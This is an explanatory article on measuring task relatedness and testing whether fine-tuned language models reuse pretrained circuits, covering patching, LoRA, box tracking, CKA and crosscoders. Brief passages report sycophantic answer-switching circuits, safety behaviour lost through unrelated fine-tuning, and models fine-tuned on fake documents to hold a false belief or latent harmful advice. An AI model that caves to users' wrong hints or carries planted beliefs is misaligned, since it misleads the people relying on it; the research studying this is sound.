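# Measuring task relatedness to predict whether fine-tuning reuses pretrained mechanisms

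## Fine-tuning, mechanisms and task relatedness

Transfer learning means training a model on one body of data and then adapting it to a different task. For language models, this happens in two stages. In pretraining, developers train a network on a very large mixture of text, and sometimes images or audio, to produce a base model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In fine-tuning, they train the base model further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. Task relatedness loosely refers to any score researchers use to describe how much one task, or pretraining as a whole, helps with another.

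When pretraining improves performance on a new task, the fine-tuned model may be using mechanisms the base model already had, or fine-tuning may have altered or replaced them. Researchers designed most relatedness scores to predict performance, so using the scores to predict mechanism reuse requires a separate argument.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion parameters, could track the contents of boxes. They gave it descriptions of seven labelled boxes ("The apple is in box F", and so on), followed by the prompt "Box F contains the". A model that tracks the boxes continues with "apple", while guessing among the seven objects is right one time in seven. The descriptions put the object before the label and the prompt puts it after, so the model cannot succeed by finding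 the longest matching stretch of text and copying what follows. Prakash and colleagues then ran the same test on versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic expressions, which contain no boxes, so any effect of this training on box tracking is indirect.

### What fine-tuning changes

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a loss, a single number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For a language model and a dataset of prompts $x$ with wanted continuations $y$, the usual loss is

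$$L(\Phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for all the weights and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the continuation, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss is low when the model gives each correct next token a high probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and each training step moves the weights a little way against it:

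$$\Phi \leftarrow \Phi - \eta \, \nabla L(\Phi)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step length. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) notes that fine-tuning often uses a learning rate one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average, which tends to keep the model close to where it started.

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$, may move every one of them, and ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. The update $\Delta\Phi$ then has as many entries as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it. For an input vector $x$ the layer computes

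$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 at $r = 8$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model.

LoRA leaves the pretrained weights $W_0$ unchanged, but this does not guarantee that the pretrained mechanisms survive, because the network applies the sum $W_0 + BA$. The low rank of $BA$ limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not how far it can move along them. The comparison by Prakash and colleagues includes two arithmetic models trained on the same data, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it.

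### Components, features and circuits

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes from a particular input, while its weights stay the same across inputs. LLaMA-7B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a running vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and MLP block to this vector.

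An attention head combines information across tokens. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), a head at position $i$ computes positive attention weights $a_{i,j}$ that sum to one over the positions $j$ up to and including $i$. The head then adds $\sum_j a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to the stream, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies from that position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

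*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual account that attention mainly moves information between tokens, while MLP layers do more of the abstract processing. Box tracking mostly requires retrieving a word from earlier in the text, so Prakash and colleagues searched for its mechanism only among the attention heads and left every MLP block in place.

Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are components, which a researcher can switch off or swap one at a time. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a property of the input, such as "this is the third box in the list". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes components as parts of the architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables that the model uses. A feature may depend on many heads, each of which may take part in several features. Researchers often look for features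 with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

A mechanism is a set of components that together compute something a behaviour depends on. The term "circuit" is defined more precisely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information through the residual stream, and defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Researchers test causal responsibility by intervening on the network. In activation patching, for instance, they replace one component's activation with the value it takes on a different input and measure how the output changes.

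Researchers can choose how finely to divide a network into components. In the models that Li and Subramani study, counting heads and whole MLP blocks gives between 234 and 1,188 nodes per model, while counting neurons gives between 229,376 and 350,208. The claim that two mechanisms use the same components is much weaker when the unit is an entire MLP block.

Prakash and colleagues identified a circuit of 72 attention heads, in four groups, for box tracking in the base LLaMA-7B. Suppose the description says that Box F contains the apple, and the question is "Box F contains the". Structure-reader heads collect information about the Box F clause at the "F" in the description. At the "F" in the question, position-detector heads use that information to find the correct object's position in the list. Position-transmitter heads carry this position to the last token, where value-fetcher heads use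 it to attend to "apple" and copy it into the output.

Arithmetic training could leave these heads doing what they did before, perhaps more sharply. It could also leave them intact but add a small change later in the network, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. The heads would still locate the apple, but the wrapper would turn the answer into, say, a number. Or training could rebuild the heads, so that other components take over the tracking or nothing does. A model with rebuilt heads may well give the same answers as one with untouched heads, and we can distinguish them only by intervening inside the network.

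### Four outcomes a score might predict

A high relatedness score is used to predict an outcome of fine-tuning, but the literature is not always clear about which one. The most obvious candidate is the fine-tuned model's final accuracy on its target task, which is arithmetic in the example.

Transfer gain is the target performance with the source training minus the target performance without it. A gain below zero is called negative transfer. Ranking tasks by transfer gain can give a different order from ranking them by final accuracy. In an invented example, a pretrained model reaches 0.90 on one task and 0.60 on another after fine-tuning, while an identical network starting from random weights reaches 0.85 and 0.20. Final accuracy is higher on the first task, but the gain is higher on the second (0.40 versus 0.05). A relatedness score can therefore predict one ranking but not the other.

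Forgetting is the loss of an ability the base model had. If LLaMA-7B answers fewer box questions correctly after the arithmetic training, it has forgotten some box tracking. This drop also counts as a negative transfer gain from arithmetic (the source task) to box tracking (the target task), as long as the model isn't trained on boxes afterwards.

A fine-tuned model reuses a mechanism if it solves the new task with components that did the same job in the base model, as shown by intervention. The box experiment does not quite fit this definition, because it tests a different task from the one in the fine-tuning data. It shows whether the arithmetic-tuned model still tracks boxes with the old heads, but not whether the model also does arithmetic with them.

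None of the other outcomes implies reuse. Given enough training data, a model can reach high final accuracy with rebuilt heads, and forgetting can occur even when the heads are perfectly preserved under a wrapper. Some of the confusion arises because writers on transfer learning use "reuse" more loosely. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) defines transferability as a measure of how effectively a new task can reuse knowledge from a source task. Formally, this is the expected accuracy or log-likelihood on the target task after keeping the source model's feature extractor and retraining only the classifier. The extractor cannot change in this setup, so the experiment's design guarantees reuse. When fine-tuning can alter all the weights, the same formula measures performance but does not show whether the model still uses its pretrained mechanisms.

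### Related to another task, or to the base model

Some scores compare the target task with another task, such as arithmetic with box tracking. Others compare it with everything the base model learned in pretraining, such as arithmetic with what LLaMA-7B learned. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish dataset transferability, which requires the source and target data but doesn't depend on the choice of model, from model transferability, which depends on a particular source model. They add that dataset transferability could in principle be the model transferability of the best possible source model, reasoning that architecture matters little given enough capacity and good training.

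That argument is less helpful for predicting reuse. If the base model never learned the computation that two tasks share, there is nothing to reuse, however close the tasks are. Reuse depends on what the particular network contains, which is a reason to compare the task with the model. But comparing it with the whole model yields a single number, which doesn't identify the mechanism the new task will draw on. Studying the tracking heads specifically requires bringing back box tracking as a second task and examining what the two tasks have in common inside the network.

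The word "task" is also awkward to apply to pretraining. Wang and colleagues define a task as a set of possible labels together with a function that assigns them to inputs. By that definition, pretraining a language model is one task, next-token prediction, which includes both box tracking and arithmetic. Researchers have to measure how much of each the model learned.

### When each measure becomes available

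Wang and colleagues also sort measures by whether they can be computed before, during or after training on the target task. The table sorts scores used as evidence of relatedness by the same three stages.

| Stage | Measures | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Fisher-information task embeddings; transferability estimators; representation similarity; base-model loss and few-shot accuracy (a handful of worked examples in the prompt); gradient similarity at the base weights; overlap of the components that two tasks use in the base model | Target examples and a base model or small probe network; for some, source data as well |
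| During fine-tuning | Gradient similarity along the training run | Gradients at successive points of the run |
| After fine-tuning | Transfer affinity matrices; cosine similarity of task vectors (each the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights); overlap of components between base and fine-tuned model | One or more finished fine-tuned models |

The groups are not sharply separated. Wang and colleagues place representational similarity analysis, which compares the activations of two networks, among the measures that can be computed before fine-tuning, but they list a target model as one of its inputs. The analysis therefore requires a network already trained on the target task, even if only a small one.

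Scores from the top row depend only on the base model and the data, so they are the same whether the model is then fine-tuned with LoRA or by updating every weight, and whether the learning rate is small or large. If those choices affect what happens to the tracking heads, no top-row score can fully predict reuse. Scores from the bottom row do reflect these choices, but they are available only after fine-tuning, so they can serve as predictions only for the next model or the next pair of tasks.

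### Why anyone wants the prediction

Much of the demand for measures of task relatedness comes from people choosing a base model or a dataset. Someone with a small set of medical images and a hundred candidate models can avoid fine-tuning most of them if a quickly computed score ranks the best few near the top. Such a score can also help decide which extra data to train on first. For these purposes, the score should predict final accuracy or transfer gain, and it doesn't matter which attention heads the fine-tuned model uses.

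Reuse of pretrained mechanisms affects whether the behaviours that developers train into or out of a model will last. If fine-tuning only masks an unwanted mechanism, later training on a task that uses the mechanism may bring it back. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety behaviour this way by fine-tuning on a downstream task that looks unrelated. Developers could use a score that predicted reuse to identify such tasks in advance. Language models also often give up a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ask in *Many Biases, One Circuit* whether alignment training creates the attention heads behind this habit or finds them already in the base model. If the heads come from pretraining, cleaner alignment data might change how strongly the model uses them, but would not by itself remove them.

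## How to tell whether a fine-tuned model reuses a pretrained mechanism

Testing whether a relatedness score predicts reuse requires a separate measure of reuse, and accuracy does not measure it. Researchers typically locate the components behind a behaviour in the base model, look for them in the fine-tuned model, and check whether they still perform the same function.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

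Activation patching needs two inputs. The model handles the clean input correctly, for instance the list of boxes followed by "Box F contains the". The corrupted input changes whatever decides the answer, say by asking about Box Q. To score one edge, meaning one connection that carries a component's output to a later component, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the activation $e_{\text{corr}}$ on that edge.
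2. Run the model on the clean input and record a metric $L$, often the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one.
3. Run the clean input again, but overwrite the edge's activation with $e_{\text{corr}}$ and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Take the change in the metric as the edge's score:

$$\left| L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \right|$$

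The "do" marks an intervention: the researcher sets the value instead of observing it.

Step 3 costs a full run of the model for every edge. A transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block (the shape of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use), has 156 components but 32,491 edges, by the counting rule in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the scores together from two forward runs and one backward run, the pass that computes gradients:

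$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

An edge's score is the change in activation that patching would cause, multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. Edge attribution patching averages this score over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by the size of their averages and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit.

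The estimate is rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found that estimated patching scores only weakly matched the true scores ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. Even so, on two of three tasks the method was better than the earlier automatic search at recovering circuits that human researchers had already mapped. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimates to shortlist edges and then actually patching those edges.

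The direction of the patch also matters. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. When several components in sequence must all work, noising finds every one of them and denoising finds only the last, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). When any one of several parallel components is enough, the pattern reverses. So if fine-tuning adds a backup pathway, noising may no longer detect a head that works exactly as it did before, which can mislead a comparison between models.

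### The same circuit before and after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues found their box-tracking circuit with path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces only what one head sends to another. They used 300 prompts, each paired with a noise prompt with a random question, labels and objects, and scored each path by the relative drop in the probability of the correct object. They began with the heads that act most directly on the output and worked backwards to the heads that feed them. This gave 90 heads, and they kept the 72 that contributed at least 1%.

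To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. They divided this by the intact model's accuracy to get a ratio called faithfulness. They then evaluated the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, including Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on user conversations.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model accuracy | 72-head circuit | Random heads | Faithfulness |
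|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The random column averages ten random sets with the same number of heads at each token position. These sets score well below 0.14, the score expected from guessing among the seven objects, so the ablation has evidently broken the model. The control shows that an arbitrary set of 72 heads is not enough, but a different, well-chosen set might still have worked.

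Repeating the search from scratch in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B produced much larger circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. So at most 41% of the heads in the new circuits are old ones, but the old heads alone deliver 88 to 89% of the accuracy. Reuse in the same model therefore looks much lower when measured by overlap than by faithfulness.

Evidence that heads still matter after fine-tuning doesn't show that they do the same job. To test what the heads do, Prakash and colleagues used pairs of prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. Suppose the original prompt puts the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and ends with a question about Box X. A second prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in three other boxes and ends with a question about the third. The researchers copy a group of heads' activations from the second run into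 the first. If those heads carry the position of the answer, the model should output "cross", the third object in the original prompt. If they carry the object itself, it should output "computer".

In all four models, the position-detector and position-transmitter heads carried position and the value-fetcher heads carried the object, more accurately after arithmetic training. The structure-reader heads, the fourth group, responded to none of the tests. Prakash and colleagues named them from their attention patterns alone, so it remains a guess that they do the same thing in all four models.

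In their last experiment, they patched activations across models, running LLaMA-7B and Goat-7B on the same prompt and copying the outputs of selected heads from Goat-7B into LLaMA-7B. Copying the value-fetcher heads' outputs was enough to raise the base model to Goat-7B's accuracy, and copying those of the position-transmitter heads produced part of the gain. The result also held for FLoat-7B. It shows which heads account for the improvement and that the base model can use activations from the tuned one, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had changed how the heads encode information.

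### When the base model cannot do the task

LLaMA-7B could already track which object was in which box fairly well, so it had a mechanism that fine-tuning could preserve. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, not the Wang and colleagues who define transferability) instead uses mathematical tasks on which the base model does badly. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, correctly answered 46.9% of additions and subtractions within 100 and correctly continued 15.7% of number sequences. Full fine-tuning raised these to 96.8% and 91.5%.

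They extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints with a refinement of edge attribution patching, called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over $m$ points on the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one:

$$\left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x) \right|$$

Wang and colleagues used $m = 5$ and kept the top 5% of edges. They calculated separate change rates for nodes and edges by counting how many entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, averaging those counts, and dividing by the number in the initial circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit mostly by rewiring old components, whereas Prakash and colleagues describe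 an old circuit with additions.

Part of that gap comes from how nodes are counted, since a node leaves the circuit only when it loses all its edges. In the GPT-2-sized network above, the top 5% is about 1,600 edges, or roughly ten per component, so a component can lose most of its connections and still count as unchanged.

Noise in the method also inflates the edge changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG returns significantly different circuits when researchers resample the prompts from the same distribution. EAP-IG's approximation causes only part of this variation, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that importance scores vary from input to input even with exact interventions, at least in GPT-2 small on two standard tasks. Circuits are still more stable than chance. In *Explanation Multiplicity*,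 circuits from different defensible analytic choices scored 0.27 on an instability measure, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Wang and colleagues checked that their circuits survive changes to the prompts better than those of an untrained network, but they did not subtract this background variation from their change rate.

One of their experiments suggests that the edge changes are more than noise. They gave extra LoRA rank either to the five layers whose edges had changed most or to five random layers, with the same number of trained parameters. Accuracy on addition and subtraction within 300 was 82.7% with the chosen layers and 77.5% with the random ones.

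If the rewiring is real, defining reuse by shared nodes is too loose, because a head that reads from different earlier components and feeds different later ones may be doing a new job. Circuits for unrelated tasks also often share most of their components. Defining reuse by shared edges can be too strict, because a head could receive the same information by another route and use it as before. Comparing nodes and edges can help a researcher decide where to look, but only a test of function, like the position swap, can show whether the head does the same job.

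The base model's poor performance on the task also makes reuse harder to establish. Wang and colleagues found circuits in the untuned models with faithfulness above 77%, but faithfulness here measures agreement with the full model's output. A circuit that reproduces a model's wrong answers contains no working mechanism for the task. Finding the same nodes after fine-tuning shows that training used parts that were already active on addition prompts, but not that it reused an ability to add.

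### Pruning, probing and reverse fine-tuning

Jain et al. (2023) trained small transformers on artificial strings so they could control exactly what pretraining taught, instead of relying on circuits found by search. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. They varied the share of pretraining prompts about b from 0.1% to 30%. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

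A model that learns to count b's by counting a's and adding one has learned a wrapper around its pretrained ability. If $f$ is the old ability to count a's, the new behaviour is $g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1$. The model answers correctly on the fine-tuning data, where strings were built to have one more b than a's, and incorrectly on strings without that pattern. The models behaved this way when pretraining had rarely included counting b's.

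Jain and colleagues then pruned the fine-tuned model, searching for the neurons whose removal most improved the old task, counting a's. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it correspondingly worse at counting b's. They also trained a linear probe on each layer's output to predict the number of a's. The probes still worked in most settings. They did much worse only when the fine-tuning learning rate was larger, a tenth of the pretraining rate, and few pretraining examples had required counting b's.

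Probing shows that the information is present in the activations, though the model may no longer use it. Pruning is a causal test. Here it supports reuse in the strict sense, because the new behaviour collapses as the old one returns, although from a developer's point of view the model reused the wrong mechanism.

Reverse fine-tuning retrains a model on a task it has apparently lost the ability to do. If the ability comes back in far fewer steps than a model without that history needs, the first round of fine-tuning probably left most of the mechanism in place. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had often practiced counting b's in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with a wrapper over the old ability took about 3,000 steps, a modest advantage over the control, which had pretrained on counting b's but never a's and needed 4,500 steps and the larger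 learning rate.

The same team repeated the test with models trained on short children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop writing plot twists. Under one of their training recipes, 12% of the fine-tuned model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for a control pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so the result depends on when a researcher measures it.

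Fast relearning shows that a short training run can restore the fine-tuned model's ability to do the old task. Either an intact mechanism under a wrapper or useful fragments of a damaged mechanism could explain this, so relearning speed also cannot identify the components responsible.

### Weight distance and representation similarity

Circuit experiments are laborious, so researchers often fall back on measures of overall change. The simplest is the distance the weights moved, relative to their starting size:

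$$\frac{\lVert \Phi_{\text{ft}} - \Phi_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert}$$

Fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot while moving the weights only a small distance, as the wrappers of 5 to 15 neurons show, and the weights can also move a large distance without changing behaviour at all. For example, in an MLP block whose nonlinearity leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, doubling every weight into a neuron and halving every weight out of it leaves the block's output exactly the same. The layers that change most are also not necessarily the ones that matter most for the task.

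Representation similarity compares activations instead of weights. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, use centred kernel alignment (CKA), the most common such measure in deep learning. A researcher passes the same $n$ inputs through both models and collects one layer's activations in two matrices, $X$ for the base model and $Y$ for the fine-tuned one, with a row per input and with each column shifted to average zero. In its usual linear form,

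$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number comes from computing, for each model, a table of dot products between every pair of inputs, and taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is 1 when the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 when the arrangements have nothing in common.

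CKA is unaffected by rotations of a layer's activations, which is a problem for measuring reuse. If fine-tuning shuffled a layer's neurons so that each took over another's role, and later layers adjusted to match, CKA between the layer's activations before and after fine-tuning would be exactly 1, even though no neuron does what it did before. CKA also reflects every input property the layer encodes, weighted by variance, so a large change in a property irrelevant to the task can lower the score even when the task's mechanism is unchanged.

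Raw CKA values are hard to interpret. Goerttler and Obermayer found that early layers change less than late ones even when a small image network trains from random weights, so an early layer that barely changes in fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model is reusing it. Their comparison using random labels was more informative. They pretrained the network on photographs in ten classes, then fine-tuned it on the same kind of images with random labels. Its representations ended up closer to those of its random starting weights than to the pretrained ones. When they fine-tuned on house-number images with true labels instead, the representations stayed closer to the pretrained ones. CKA can thus detect wholesale loss of pretrained structure, but only at the level of a layer.

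### Crosscoders and transcoder adapters

Features offer a finer unit than layers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. It encodes both models' activations on a text into one short list of active features, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder, so that every feature $i$ has a direction $d_i^{\text{base}}$ in the base model and a direction $d_i^{\text{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned one. The relative lengths of the two serve as a measure of whose feature it is:

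$$R_i^{\text{base}} = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

A feature with a score near 1 exists only in the base model, one near 0.5 is shared, and one near 0 appeared with fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that ordinary crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because training rewards reconstructing common features, and the new ones are rare and faint. Their version adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations and reserves features for it. On ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, it found features that controlled the quirk in all ten, while the best earlier variant did so in six. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method does not appear to produce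 false differences.

A feature that looks new by this measure may still correspond to something the base model can use. One of the ten models was fine-tuned on fake documents stating that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model normally rejects this claim, but it endorsed the claim when Kassem and colleagues added the corresponding direction to its activations. From a similar result with harmful advice, they infer that the base model already had the capability but that it was normally inactive. The experiment shows only that the base model's later layers respond to the direction when someone adds it, not whether the base model ever produces it unaided.

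*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models the change in computation directly. At each layer, a sparse network $T$, the adapter, runs beside the base model's MLP block and learns the difference between its output and the fine-tuned block's, so that $\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{ft}}(x)$. The paper applies this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained to produce long chains of reasoning. Every adapter feature is new computation by construction, but a language model that sorted a sample of them judged only 8.6% to concern reasoning behaviour.

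Hu, Ward and colleagues traced the reasoning model's use of "wait" to 5,623 of about 229,000 features. Removing these features cut the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, while removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. The features that promote "wait" took their input almost entirely from the tokens and from base-model computation, with little from other adapter features. So the adapter's computation probably acts on representations the base model already had.

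The method cannot confirm that last step, because the text that activates an adapter feature shows when the new computation switches on but not whether the base model already represented the same property. The adapters also cover only MLP blocks, so they miss changes to attention heads, the only components Prakash and colleagues looked for the box-tracking mechanism in.

### What a claim of reuse should rest on

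Nobody has yet tested in these experiments whether Goat-7B does arithmetic with heads that LLaMA-7B already used for another task. To support the claim that it does, a researcher would first have to find the arithmetic circuit in Goat-7B and the older circuit in LLaMA-7B, and show that they use the same components. The two circuits would have to overlap more than two random sets of the same size. The researcher would also have to compare how much the older circuit changes after fine-tuning with how much the circuit found differs between two searches of the base model on fresh prompts.

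The heads would also have to perform the same function. If we write down the predicted answer before making a swap like the one with the cross and the computer, the swap should produce that answer in both models and on both tasks.

The heads must also have a causal effect on the new task. Disabling them in Goat-7B should damage its arithmetic more than disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers and at the same token positions. A stricter test copies the base model's outputs for those heads into Goat-7B, reversing the direction of Prakash and colleagues' cross-model patching. If Goat-7B can still do arithmetic, the heads' original computation was sufficient, and fine-tuning changed only the computation around it.

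## Why accuracy after fine-tuning does not show reuse

Establishing reuse by intervention takes a lot of work, whereas anyone who fine-tunes a model measures its accuracy anyway. Benchmarks of transferability estimators therefore mostly check whether a score ranks models by accuracy. Those results don't show whether the score predicts reuse, because a model can be accurate without reusing its pretrained mechanisms, and it can keep a mechanism and still answer wrongly.

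### Four combinations of accuracy and reuse

| Accuracy | Pretrained mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reused | LLaMA-7B tracks boxes with its old heads after arithmetic training |
| High | Altered or replaced | A model learns to answer science questions while its circuit for them changes |
| Low | Kept | Training on new facts hides old facts that the model still stores |
| Low | Lost | Longer training on new facts erodes the old ones |

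Box tracking is the reassuring case, because the base model's heads alone still delivered most of Goat-7B's accuracy.

A model can reach high accuracy after fine-tuning even though its mechanisms have changed. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on science questions and looked for the attention heads responsible for its answers before and after training. The base model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of those in the network. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the new circuit contained only 52% of them. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised this to 68%. Across training runs, the supervised models that scored higher on the science questions kept fewer of the old heads.

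The 52% is only slightly above chance, because the supervised model's circuit includes 46% of all heads, and a random set of that size would contain about 46% of the old circuit's heads. Still, a change in which heads are used does not prove that the computation changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searches on inputs from different frequency bands found structurally different circuits whose internal representations were interchangeable. Some of the changes in Qwen's circuit may likewise leave the computation unchanged, or come from noise in the search.

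In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to diagnose chest X-rays. It reached an AUC of 0.800 when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 0.796 when it started from random weights. (AUC is a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.) The network that started from random weights had no pretrained mechanisms to reuse, so the pretrained network's score is not evidence that it reused any.

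A model can have low accuracy while its mechanism is intact, and this is easiest to demonstrate with facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B, whose answers (home towns, employers and so on) came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered although the model was never trained on A again, and finally declined slowly.

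Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a minimal memory model. Each fact has a key, a vector that stands for the question:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the part $\mu$, $e_i$ belongs to fact $i$ alone, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. Training on the new facts then moves the hidden state $h_a$ of every old fact at approximately the same rate,

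$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

where $\bar\delta_B$ is the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their hidden states. The shift pushes every prediction towards B's list, so the model stops giving A's answers. But it is the same for all old facts, so the differences that distinguish them survive. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the transformer's output scores for A's facts, the collapse disappeared.

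They found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of facts it had known fell both when they trained it on invented people and when they trained it on real products. Recall recovered by itself in the run with invented people but fell steadily in the run with products, where anyone looking at the accuracy curve would have concluded that the model was losing the facts. Yet removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored most of them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

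The slow decline is the real loss. As changes specific to each fact accumulate and old hidden states drift towards the answers of new facts with similar keys, subtracting the common shift helps less and less. Even then, the old mechanism may not be entirely lost. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a model that fine-tuning had corrupted on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. After three epochs (passes through the data) of retraining on clean examples, a circuit resembling the original had returned, and it alone accounted for 88% of the model's performance. Either traces of the old mechanism guided the retraining, or the same data led to the same solution twice.

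### The dispute over reuse in image models

Researchers who study image models have argued about reuse for years, mostly using accuracy as evidence. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on photographs, clip art, chest X-rays and quick line drawings, in decreasing order of similarity to ImageNet. Pretraining helped most on the photographs, as expected if the networks reused visual features. But it also helped on the X-rays and drawings, and it sped up training on all four.

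To separate these effects, they cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them, with blocks ranging from the whole image down to single pixels. Shuffling single pixels preserves only the distribution of pixel values, so edge and shape detectors are useless. Pretraining's relative advantage shrank as the blocks got smaller on photographs and clip art, but not on drawings. Pretrained networks also learned at a fairly steady speed across block sizes, while networks starting from random weights slowed down drastically as the blocks got smaller. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore did not come from visual features.

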